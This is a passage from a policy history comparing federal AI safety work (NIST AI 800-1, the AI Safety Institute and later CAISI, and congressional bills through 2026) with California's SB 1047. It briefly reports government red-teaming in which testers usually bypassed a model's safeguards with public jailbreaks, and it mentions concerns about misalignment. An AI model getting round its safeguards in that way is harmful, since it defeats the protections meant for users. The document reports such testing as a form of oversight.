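*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), published by the U.S. AI Safety Institute as NIST AI 800-1, also came out on 26 July and was the federal document closest to SB 1047's subject. It concerned people who deliberately use a model to do harm, whether by building weapons, attacking computer systems, deceiving others, or generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It set out seven objectives and 21 practices for reaching them. Each practice came with recommendations and a list of documents that a company could share to show what it had done.

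| Objective | What the Institute recommended | Closest duty in SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate misuse | List likely attackers and their aims; estimate a model's abilities before building it | Describe in the protocol how the company would test for unreasonable risk |
| Plan for it | Decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and what to do if safeguards are not ready | Adopt the protocol before training, with conditions for a shutdown |
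| Prevent theft | Match security to the danger; halt development if the risk of theft is too high | Put cybersecurity protections in place before training |
| Measure the risk | Test for dangerous abilities; have independent experts try to defeat the safeguards | Assess the model before release and keep records that would let others repeat the tests |
| Control release | Release only if the risk is within the company's own limit | Do not release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains |
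| Respond after release | Watch for misuse, prepare for incidents, protect staff and researchers who report problems | Report incidents within 72 hours; protect whistleblowers |
| Be transparent | Publish regular reports and give details to independent outsiders | Publish redacted protocols and audit reports |

A developer that followed the draft would have done much of what SB 1047 required. In some respects it would have done more, since the bill did not require companies to offer bounties for flaws or to promise not to sue researchers who tested their models in good faith. The main difference was that under the draft a company set its own limit on risk, whereas under the bill a court could have found that limit unreasonable.

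Under the draft, a developer worried about pathogens would first describe the likely attacker, perhaps a small group with some training in biology, and judge how much the model would help the group beyond the tools it already had. The developer would then decide how much extra help was unacceptable. Before training, it would estimate the new model's abilities from those of similar models, and if the estimate was uncertain, it would consider testing during training as well.

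Once it had a model, the developer could begin with quick automated tests and turn to slower, more exact ones if the first results were worrying or unclear. Outside experts would then try to get the model's help despite its safeguards. The developer would compare the experts' time, skill and money with an attacker's and allow for any gap. If the experts succeeded, the developer could add safeguards and test again, or delay or cancel the release.

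The Institute did not prescribe a test or a passing score for any of these steps. It called each practice a suggestion and accepted that other practices might work as well. A company that chose a different method could explain why it was at least as effective.

Wiener correctly called the document a draft, whereas Gandhi had counted it as published guidance. Its cover read "Initial Public Draft", and the legislature passed the bill before the public comment period closed on 9 September. The Institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in her CSIS interview on 31 July that the Institute would finish the document later that year, but added that "finalizing is a relative term" because what was true then might not be true in six months. In early 2025 the Institute was still collecting comments on a second draft.

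Kelly's remark weakens the argument that California should have waited for a finished standard, because she was in charge and did not expect one in the usual sense. Whether the advice was in draft or final form also made little difference to developers, who could use it from the day it appeared and would still have been free to ignore it once it was final.

The Institute received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. One came from SIIA, the software trade group that in May had asked California to let NIST finish its work first. SIIA sent its letter, *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), to Kelly on the last day of the comment period. In its summary of the letter, SIIA said the Institute should acknowledge how limited the measurement of misuse still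 was, and should label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer. If the Institute had agreed, the finished document would have contained goals that nobody yet knew how to meet, and SIIA could have made the same objection to a law based on it.

The draft of AI 800-1 also left out part of what SB 1047 covered, and finishing it would not have added that part. The bill's definition of critical harm included serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, but the Institute had excluded accidents from the draft's scope. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the danger of losing control of AI, raised this exclusion in MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It asked for later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

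### Measuring the danger

Researchers validate a test of catastrophic risk by checking that its results predict whether a model makes a catastrophe easier to cause. In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute listed seven reasons why this was difficult.

Some of the difficulties concerned the models. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so a developer cannot foresee every misuse. A model's performance on one task may be a poor guide to its performance on another, even a similar one. A cheap test might suggest a dangerous ability that a more realistic test does not confirm. No one could predict precisely how a model's abilities would grow with its size. The Institute called the relationship between size and any given risk uncertain, which gave some support to Newsom's later objection that the bill singled out models by size and cost.

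Knowing what a model can do does not establish how likely harm is, because an attacker may also need laboratories, materials and a way to spread a weapon. The Institute added that controls on physical materials might matter much more than the model. Lofgren and Eshoo made a similar case for such controls in August. The Institute also cited the paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues that Lofgren used.

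Methods for checking safeguards were at an early stage. Information about weapons might be secret, and developers might lack staff who understood it. This supported OpenAI's claim that federal expertise was necessary. Testers also found it hard to imitate determined criminals, who might have more time, and some realistic experiments would have been dangerous or unethical.

Several papers cited in the Institute's notes show what researchers could and could not establish in 2024. Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, had teams plan biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups. This was reassuring about the models of the day, but the study compared only plans, so it could not show whether a model would help someone with laboratory work. Mary Phuong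 and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini models for several dangerous abilities and found no strong ones, though they did report early warning signs.

Others questioned how much to rely on such results. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors could not examine a model rigorously if they could only send it questions and read its answers. Tom Davidson and colleagues found that developers could make a model much more capable without expensive retraining, for example by giving it better tools. A test at release could therefore understate what the model might do a year later.

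All this supports Lofgren's description of the science. But the Institute recommended that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimated and the risk they would accept, and consider a larger margin when the danger was more severe or less certain. It did not advise them to wait for better tests. If other safeguards were insufficient, it said, a company might need to make major changes to its plans or not develop the model. The Institute was advising companies and took no position on state law, but its advice fits poorly with the view that nothing useful can be required until measurement improves.

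On 14 December 2023, eight weeks before Wiener introduced SB 1047, Lofgren and Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the new Institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists the other signers as Haley Stevens, Mike Collins, Foushee and Jay Obernolte. The letter's signers urged NIST to be careful about which AI safety research it funded. They complained that findings in the field often relied on one another and had not faced enough criticism from outside experts, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. Lofgren and Eshoo repeated the point about definitions in their letter of 19 August 2024.

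The letter shows that Lofgren did not invent her scientific objection to defeat a California bill, and that she knew the Institute was starting from a weak base. Someone who believed the letter had good reason to distrust the available tests and to doubt that the Institute would soon produce better ones.

NIST's work on forensic science gives some idea of how long this can take. In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences reported that many techniques common in courtrooms had never undergone rigorous testing. After a hearing in May 2024, Lofgren asked NIST how far the field had come since then. NIST (2024) answered that it had made considerable progress, citing 182 standards, but that the field still needed a sustained research effort. Courts continued to hear forensic evidence throughout those years. Testing AI may go faster, because researchers can run the same test on a model thousands of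 times. But unlike fingerprints, AI models change, as developers replace them every few months.

### Staff, money and buildings

The Institute's leaders had strong credentials. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* named Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on the Risk Management Framework, as Kelly's chief technology officer. In April Raimondo added five more people, listed in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. One was Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety, who had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Kelly said she was also recruiting researchers from MIT and Stanford.

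The US AI Safety Institute had a small staff. A news story reposted by Awesome Capital (2025) put it at more than two dozen in February 2025, across offices in Washington and San Francisco. It was probably no larger in September 2024, since the Institute was still hiring. Britain's AI Safety Institute had about £50 million a year and dozens of technical staff, according to Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly.

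The Institute could also draw on its consortium, which had 280 members and had just set up task forces on subjects such as biosecurity and safeguards. The consortium gave it advice from people who knew the models well, including their developers, but did not give the government its own testers.

In February 2024 Lofgren joined a request for an extra $10 million to establish the Institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Congress included $10 million in that year's spending law, and four senators praised the money as initial funding in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

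But Congress had not added this money to NIST's research budget. According to Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2024), presented to the agency's advisers in June, Congress had cut NIST's own research programs from $890 million to $857 million, and NIST planned to move "up to $10M" of the reduced amount to the Institute. In the same budget account, money for community projects, which NIST passes on, rose from $62.5 million to more than $222 million. The Institute would get at most a tenth of the $100 million that SB 1047 set as the minimum cost of training a covered model.

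In May, Locascio said that NIST was spending $6 million on the Institute. She told the House Science Committee that without more money it would be "very, very tough" to keep writing guidelines, evaluating models and doing research (FedScoop, *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*, 2024). For the fiscal year beginning on 1 October 2024, the administration requested $50 million for NIST's AI work, including $40.1 million for the Institute. Axios (2024) reported that House Republicans proposed cutting NIST's budget by 6 percent. Three days before the veto, Biden signed a stopgap law that kept agencies at roughly their existing budgets until December.

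In July, the government's Technology Modernization Fund gave the Commerce and Energy departments a combined $13.8 million for the AI Safety Institute and work on nuclear emergency response, according to Nihill and Alder (2024), in *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*.

The rest of NIST was also short of money after the agency's total budget fell by 10 percent in 2024, a cut that Lofgren called "devastating" (Nextgov, *NIST’s emerging tech work will be ‘very difficult’ without sustained funding*, 2024). The agency stopped hiring and let go of students and young researchers, including some who worked on biological standards. It protected its AI work from the worst of the cuts, and Locascio said in May that it would meet every deadline in the executive order. Lucas praised NIST's AI work but worried that new responsibilities would distract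 from its core programs, and he said its resources were "spread exceptionally thin" (Taylor, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*, 2024).

A state that made its AI policy depend on the Institute would have faced a risk similar to the one that users of NIST's National Vulnerability Database faced in 2024. Organizations around the world use this catalog of software flaws to find and fix weaknesses in their computers. In February 2024 NIST scaled back the analysis it adds to each entry, and thousands of entries piled up. To recover, it committed up to $8.5 million a year from its reduced research budget, more than it was then spending on the Institute. It found the money partly by cutting university grants and work on government identity cards.

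NIST's buildings were also failing. One power cut destroyed a $6 million electron microscope and a water leak ruined another worth $2.5 million, according to a National Academies study described by the American Institute of Physics. NIST had to stop some radiation calibration services because its facilities had deteriorated. By its own count it had more than $1 billion in overdue maintenance, yet Congress cut its facilities funding from $130 million to $88 million in 2024. Poor buildings matter less for testing software than for measuring radiation, but the repairs competed with AI work for the money Congress gave NIST.

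Lofgren knew all this, because she had questioned Locascio about much of it at the May hearing. Three months later, she and Eshoo asked California to defer to federal efforts. She could reasonably have argued that Congress should fund NIST properly, but Republicans controlled the House, and its appropriators were proposing another cut.

### Access to unreleased models

On 29 August 2024, the day the California Senate gave SB 1047 its final vote, NIST announced that the US AI Safety Institute had signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set out how the Institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Institute and the companies would also study how to evaluate and reduce risks. The Institute planned to work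 with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported the agreements alongside the growing push for regulation, including the California bill. The agreements strengthened the case for federal expertise, because they let a company show an unreleased model to a government agency that can consult weapons and intelligence experts. No state had such an arrangement, and SB 1047 would not have created one. The bill would have given the Attorney General a company's safety protocol and audit reports, but no right to test the model.

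Kelly had said in July that all the leading developers had committed to work with the Institute on testing, but a month later NIST announced only two signed agreements. It reported no test results with them, and the Institute did not publish its first evaluation of a company's model until November. In written answers to the House Science Committee that autumn, after 18 October, NIST still wrote that the Institute "will pilot" testing before release, and said that more money would turn the pilot into "a reliable apparatus".

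NIST also announced no power to delay a release and no requirement that companies act on its suggestions. If the Institute had found that a model gave serious help to someone making a pathogen, it could have told the developer but would have had to rely on the developer to respond. Under SB 1047, by contrast, California could have punished a careless release but would have depended on the company and its auditors to find the danger.

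One advantage of voluntary access over SB 1047 was that the Institute could examine any model a developer was willing to share, whatever it had cost to train. Kelly said that the Institute would not limit itself to models above the executive order's computing threshold, which SB 1047 also used, because smaller and more efficient models were showing surprising improvements. She gave GPT-4o and Anthropic's Sonnet as examples.

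### Legal force

None of the guidance was binding on developers, and NIST described the practices in AI 800-1 as voluntary, but the guidance could still have some influence. Allen suggested to Kelly that a bank's chief technology officer might read the draft and ask Google or Microsoft to show that it followed the recommendations before buying its model, and Kelly agreed. Such requests would give developers a commercial reason to take precautions that protect their customers. This incentive is less likely to work for precautions against a pathogen, since most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

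The exception was the executive order's reporting rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administered. Kelly said in July that the bureau had not finished its regulations. In September the bureau proposed a rule for regular reports and invited comments until October, so the details were not settled when Newsom vetoed the bill.

The Institute's legal position was weaker than NIST's. Congress had created NIST, but the Institute still had no statute, so a later Commerce secretary could have closed it or given it different work without asking Congress. The Risk Management Framework was more secure because Congress had ordered NIST to write it, but the framework had the least to do with the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

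## Whether Congress was about to act

When OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024, a Senate committee had already approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute the statutory basis it lacked. The bill was the most substantial of the three that OpenAI had named as efforts to regulate frontier models, but it would not have required any developer to test a model. The full Senate never voted on it.

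### The bills of 2024

Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republican senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced the act on 18 April 2024. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Sens. Cantwell, Young, Blackburn, and Hickenlooper Unveil AI Innovation Act* (2024), it would have authorized the Institute to promote voluntary standards and would have created testbeds with the national laboratories, where researchers can try out AI systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's own summary lists these measures under a heading that begins with the word "Voluntary".

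The committee approved the bill on 31 July, three weeks before OpenAI's letter (LegiScan, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, 2024). It did not formally send the bill to the full Senate until 18 December (The Lobby News, 2024), and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January. The other two bills OpenAI named, on shared research resources and AI education, also got no further than committee approval in the House.

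The House had its own bill to authorize the Institute, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Jay Obernolte introduced it on 9 September with Ted Lieu, Frank Lucas and Lofgren, according to Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). Lofgren and Eshoo had asked California to defer to "federal legislative efforts" three weeks earlier, and the California legislature had finished with SB 1047 eleven days earlier. The House Science Committee approved the House bill on 11 September.

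The act would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability to study and evaluate AI systems. Modern Action, a website that helps people write to Congress, says the center's standards would have been voluntary, companies would not have had to share private data, and the center would have closed after six years unless Congress extended it. The House Science Committee listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the bill's supporters. These companies had disagreed about SB 1047, but they could easily agree on this bill because it required nothing of them.

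Lofgren, a sponsor of the bill, called it strong at the committee's meeting but said it "significantly underfunds" the work it gave NIST, FedScoop reported. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), the bill authorized $10 million, far less than the administration had requested for the Institute for the coming year.

The House and Senate bills were similar, and Democratic committee staff told FedScoop that the two chambers could settle the differences in negotiations. In November, the *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, still listed problems such as the Senate bill's failure to say which "Director" would set up the new institute. Congress passed neither bill.

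A California legislator could not have known in August that these bills would fail, so it would be unfair to judge Lofgren's advice only by what happened afterwards. But anyone could read the Senate bill. It would have given federal experts more money and a firmer legal footing, which is relevant to the arguments from federal expertise and immature standards. It would not have settled what a developer owed the public, which, according to the argument from federal authority, Congress should decide. Even if Congress had passed every bill OpenAI named, California would still have had to decide whether to set binding rules itself.

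After the veto, Angus King, Maggie Hassan and other senators proposed something more like a regulator. Their bill would have established an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill went to committee and lapsed along with the others.

### What the House task force recommended

In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force on AI, led by Obernolte and Lieu, published its report. Two task force members, Eshoo and Ami Bera, had signed the letter asking Newsom for a veto. The task force favored incremental legislation and reliance on each industry's existing regulators. It called preemption of state laws "a tool that Congress could use", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). It also recommended a study of the federal and state laws that already affected AI.

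Four months after Lofgren and Eshoo asked California to wait for federal action, their House colleagues recommended that Congress identify the existing rules. This was a reasonable first step, but it suggests that the House was not close to adopting rules for frontier models.

The Bloomberg Government article, a column by the lawyer Oliver Roberts, supported preemption and cited the delegation's letter as evidence that state and federal priorities had diverged. Roberts suggested that Congress might override state rules on training and testing frontier models, and either replace them with federal rules or have no rules at all. When House Republicans later proposed something close to the second option, California's House Democrats opposed it.

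### The members who had asked for the veto

On 3 October 2024, four days after the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to Pelosi and other members who had opposed SB 1047. MacKenzie reported that the letter focused on the bill's whistleblower protections, which the members themselves had praised. Current and former employees of AI companies had spent the year asking for a legal "right to warn", and ARI argued that nondisclosure agreements kept federal officials from learning about risks. Whistleblower protection was a fair test of the members' position because it did not have to wait for NIST.

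Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas retired from Congress three months later, and Democrats were in the minority in both chambers from January 2025, so the group had little power to pass anything. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and Obernolte and Lieu led the House version. Obernolte had opposed SB 1047, but neither he nor Lieu had signed the delegation's letter.

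One signer, Scott Peters, later co-sponsored a frontier AI bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### Attempts to stop state laws

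In 2025, Congress put more effort into preventing state AI rules than into replacing them. House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules to a budget bill, but the Senate's Byrd rule keeps matters unrelated to the budget out of such bills. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition states would have to meet to get money from a large federal broadband program, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

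The Senate's vote on the moratorium is the closest Congress has come to answering the question that Lofgren and Eshoo raised. Almost every senator voted against blocking state regulation without a federal law to replace it. But the moratorium covered far more than frontier models, so a senator could have voted against it without wanting any state to regulate those models.

Republican leaders tried again in November to preempt state AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), and failed again. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, threatened some of the affected states' broadband money, and asked officials to draft a national framework for Congress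 to pass. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed a court or Congress to override one.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required testing, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the SB 1047 veto. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Developers could not have put an advanced system on the market until it met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Those that did not comply would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill gave the testing program to the Energy Department, not to NIST or its Institute. So even if Congress had acted, it would not necessarily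 have built on the work California was supposed to wait for.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The politics had changed by spring 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. Until then, in Bullock's account, the Trump administration had mostly dismissed the security risks and focused on preempting state safety laws.

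Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft also incorporated a 2026 version of the Future of AI Innovation Act. Nearly two years after OpenAI had cited that bill, the bill's supporters were still trying to establish the Institute's successor in law. That month, the House Science Committee was working on a separate text for the same purpose.

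In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. Like SB 1047, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a large developer would have had to write, publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and hire an auditor every year. The very largest developers would also have had to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate. If that organization found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could have ordered the company to stop using or developing the model. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

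In return, states could not have imposed new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary, the clause was aimed at state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States would still have kept their general laws, presumably including negligence law. This was roughly the arrangement California's House Democrats had said in 2025 was missing, with a federal rule in place before states gave up their own, but it did not satisfy everyone who wanted a federal law. Bullock thought the June draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would still do more harm than good because it preempted so much.

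Meanwhile, senators were negotiating their own bill. In September, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. Two days later, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders to set binding standards that states could exceed. According to Hashim and Irwin in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026), a bill that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly preparing still looked far from a deal by 9 October.

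### The three proposals of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 three frontier AI proposals were pending. Hashim, Irwin and Ford found in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
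|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who would examine the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Main control on release | Government could block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | Government approval required before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
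| Stage reached | Revised in November; July version still in committee | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |

All three would go further than the federal bills OpenAI cited in 2024, and MONITOR and SAFE would in some ways go further than SB 1047, which did not require developers to get government approval. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people and let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities.

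Hashim and colleagues thought SAFE was the strongest bill and said its biggest problem was time. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress had passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would have started in July 2028, almost four years after Newsom's veto. SB 1047's annual audits were due to begin in January 2026.

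The sponsors of SAFE also thought that more than one level of government could act. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy wanted to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Lofgren and Eshoo's arguments about China and international rules applied just as much in 2026, but the sponsors did not think those arguments required states to give way.

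### What the delay shows about the states

Congress had passed none of these bills 26 months after the veto, so Wiener's prediction about Congress was right for at least that long. Schiff complained in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had failed on social media and on foreign interference online. Wiener had made much the same argument to Lofgren two years earlier.

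Congress's slowness is no evidence that California would have regulated well, that a state attorney general could judge a biological test, or that an injunction against a model would have come at the right time. SB 1047 never took effect, so there are no audits or court cases to examine. Later state bills moved toward transparency and away from liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. They can show whether a state is able to collect safety plans and incident reports, but they offer little evidence on whether it could decide that a model was too dangerous to release, which was the hardest thing SB 1047 would have required of a court.

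Critics of state action could also argue that a California law would have weakened the case for a national one. Members of Congress might have thought California had already dealt with the problem, and advocates might have focused on defending the state law.

The events of 2025 and 2026 give this argument only limited support. No state had a frontier safety law for a year after the veto, and Congress did not write one in that time. A serious House draft arrived in June 2026, soon after the Illinois legislature had passed a frontier bill. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* called the timing "probably not a coincidence". The draft was also close enough to the California and New York laws that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* could list the differences between their definitions. State laws seem to have given Congress a model and companies a reason to want a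 single rule. But Mythos and a series of incidents with AI agents that summer also pushed Congress to act, and no one can say how much each contributed.

The negotiations offer better evidence for the critics. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties and would have preempted state laws. The version Trahan released in November left stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte had not formally signed on, although Trahan said they were still talking. Republicans had wanted preemption since at least 2025, so removing it may have lost the bill support. If so, existing state laws made a national agreement harder to reach, because Congress had to decide what to do with them.

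## What happened to the federal work after the veto

### What Newsom took from the critics

Newsom mentioned the AI Safety Institute once in his veto message, citing its upcoming guidance as one example of evidence-based work, alongside his own agencies' studies of AI threats to California's critical infrastructure. He did not ask the legislature to wait for the institute.

Newsom rejected the argument that the national security side of AI was a federal matter in which California had no role. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that developers had to adopt safety protocols and that bad actors had to face severe and enforceable consequences, and SB 1047 already contained versions of both requirements.

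Newsom accepted part of the argument that standards were too immature. He called the technology "still in its infancy" and wanted any law to follow from an "empirical trajectory analysis", apparently a study of how models' abilities were developing. But he did not repeat Lofgren's point that nobody could reliably test for a critical harm. He mainly objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost. To regulate dangerous models of any size, a state would need a good way to identify them, so the law Newsom seemed to prefer would have depended more heavily on evaluations than the one he vetoed.

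On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three experts to help California write workable rules, according to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom promised to work with the legislature again in its next session. He also told the state's emergency services office, which was already studying AI risks to energy infrastructure, to study water systems next, then communications.

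Newsom therefore gave the critics a delay, but he tied it to a report by Californians. The expert group published its final report in June 2025, less than nine months after the veto. The result was close to CalChamber's September 2024 offer to support a California order or bill the following year.

### The Institute's first tests and its second draft

On 19 November 2024, seven weeks after the veto, the Institute published its first test results, a joint report with its British counterpart on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes reported on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. They had tested both models before release, under agreements the companies had signed in August, but published the results only after the models were on sale.

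The testers gave the models tasks in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and compared their scores with those of earlier models. The US team found that o1 solved 45 percent of 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent. The team also tried to get around Sonnet's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, and usually succeeded. In December, a few weeks after her staff published this result, Elizabeth Kelly said that nobody knew which safeguards worked.

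These reports are the best evidence for OpenAI's claim about federal expertise. A small government team examined unreleased models from two rival companies and found weaknesses. But the institutes warned that their time and resources were limited, and they did not say what score should make a company hold a model back. A comparison with earlier models can show that a new one is better at finding software flaws, but not how likely it is to contribute to a disaster.

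On 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office, the Institute released a second draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on misuse. NIST listed the main changes:

- an appendix describing existing ways to measure misuse risk;
- long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cybersecurity;
- more emphasis on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it;
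- advice adapted to developers who release their models openly;
- advice for other companies in the AI supply chain.

Several of these changes bear on objections to SB 1047. Lofgren had worried about the bill's effect on open models, and she cited a paper in which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued for measuring marginal risk. The appendix on evaluation came closer than anything before it to the technical groundwork she had found missing, but describing existing methods does not make them reliable.

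The U.S. AI Safety Institute took comments on the draft until 15 March 2025. Kelly had expected to finish the document in 2024, but NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. In March 2026 NIST's web page *Guidelines* (2024) still listed it as the second public draft, with comments due by the March 2025 deadline. If this was the work that SIIA and other trade associations wanted NIST to finish before California acted, a state that followed their advice would still have been waiting in December 2026.

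### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This left the Institute in place but removed the basis for the only binding federal requirement on developers, which was to report on their most powerful models.

Kelly left the Institute in February. That month Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 recently hired employees. Such cuts threatened the Institute more than older parts of the agency because the Institute was little more than a year old and most of its staff were new.

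On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). But the Institute's guidance had been voluntary and mostly in draft, so it is hard to see whom it had limited.

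The Center kept the Institute's basic method of voluntary agreements, tests and guidance. It focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the Center's current name. SB 1047 covered many of the same risks.

The Center also took on work with little connection to the bill. It assesses foreign models for hidden malicious behavior, tracks competition between countries, and represents the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave the Center five focus areas: helping AI spread through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting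 it from adversaries. Only the last two resemble the duties in SB 1047, and they concern the security of the models more than the harm the models might do.

The Center's published work followed these priorities. Its 2026 reports included assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NIST. Both are open-weight, so the Center could test them without their developers' cooperation. American buyers could use these assessments to learn about the models, but the assessments gave California no information about the companies SB 1047 mainly targeted.

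The Center also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI systems during purchasing. This gives companies some commercial reason to do well in voluntary tests, because an agency can choose not to buy a product that does badly. Gregory Allen had suggested to Kelly in 2024 that private buyers might apply similar pressure.

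### The Center in 2026

Lutnick's department had trouble keeping a director at the Center. The AI researcher Collin Burns lost the post in April 2026, four days after taking it, according to a letter from Khanna (2026), who wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer. The next director resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been acting director, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

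By the same account, the Center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In 2024, NIST planned to move up to $10 million to the Institute, while the Biden administration was asking Congress for four times as much. Since then, AI models have become far more capable and the Center has gained new duties.

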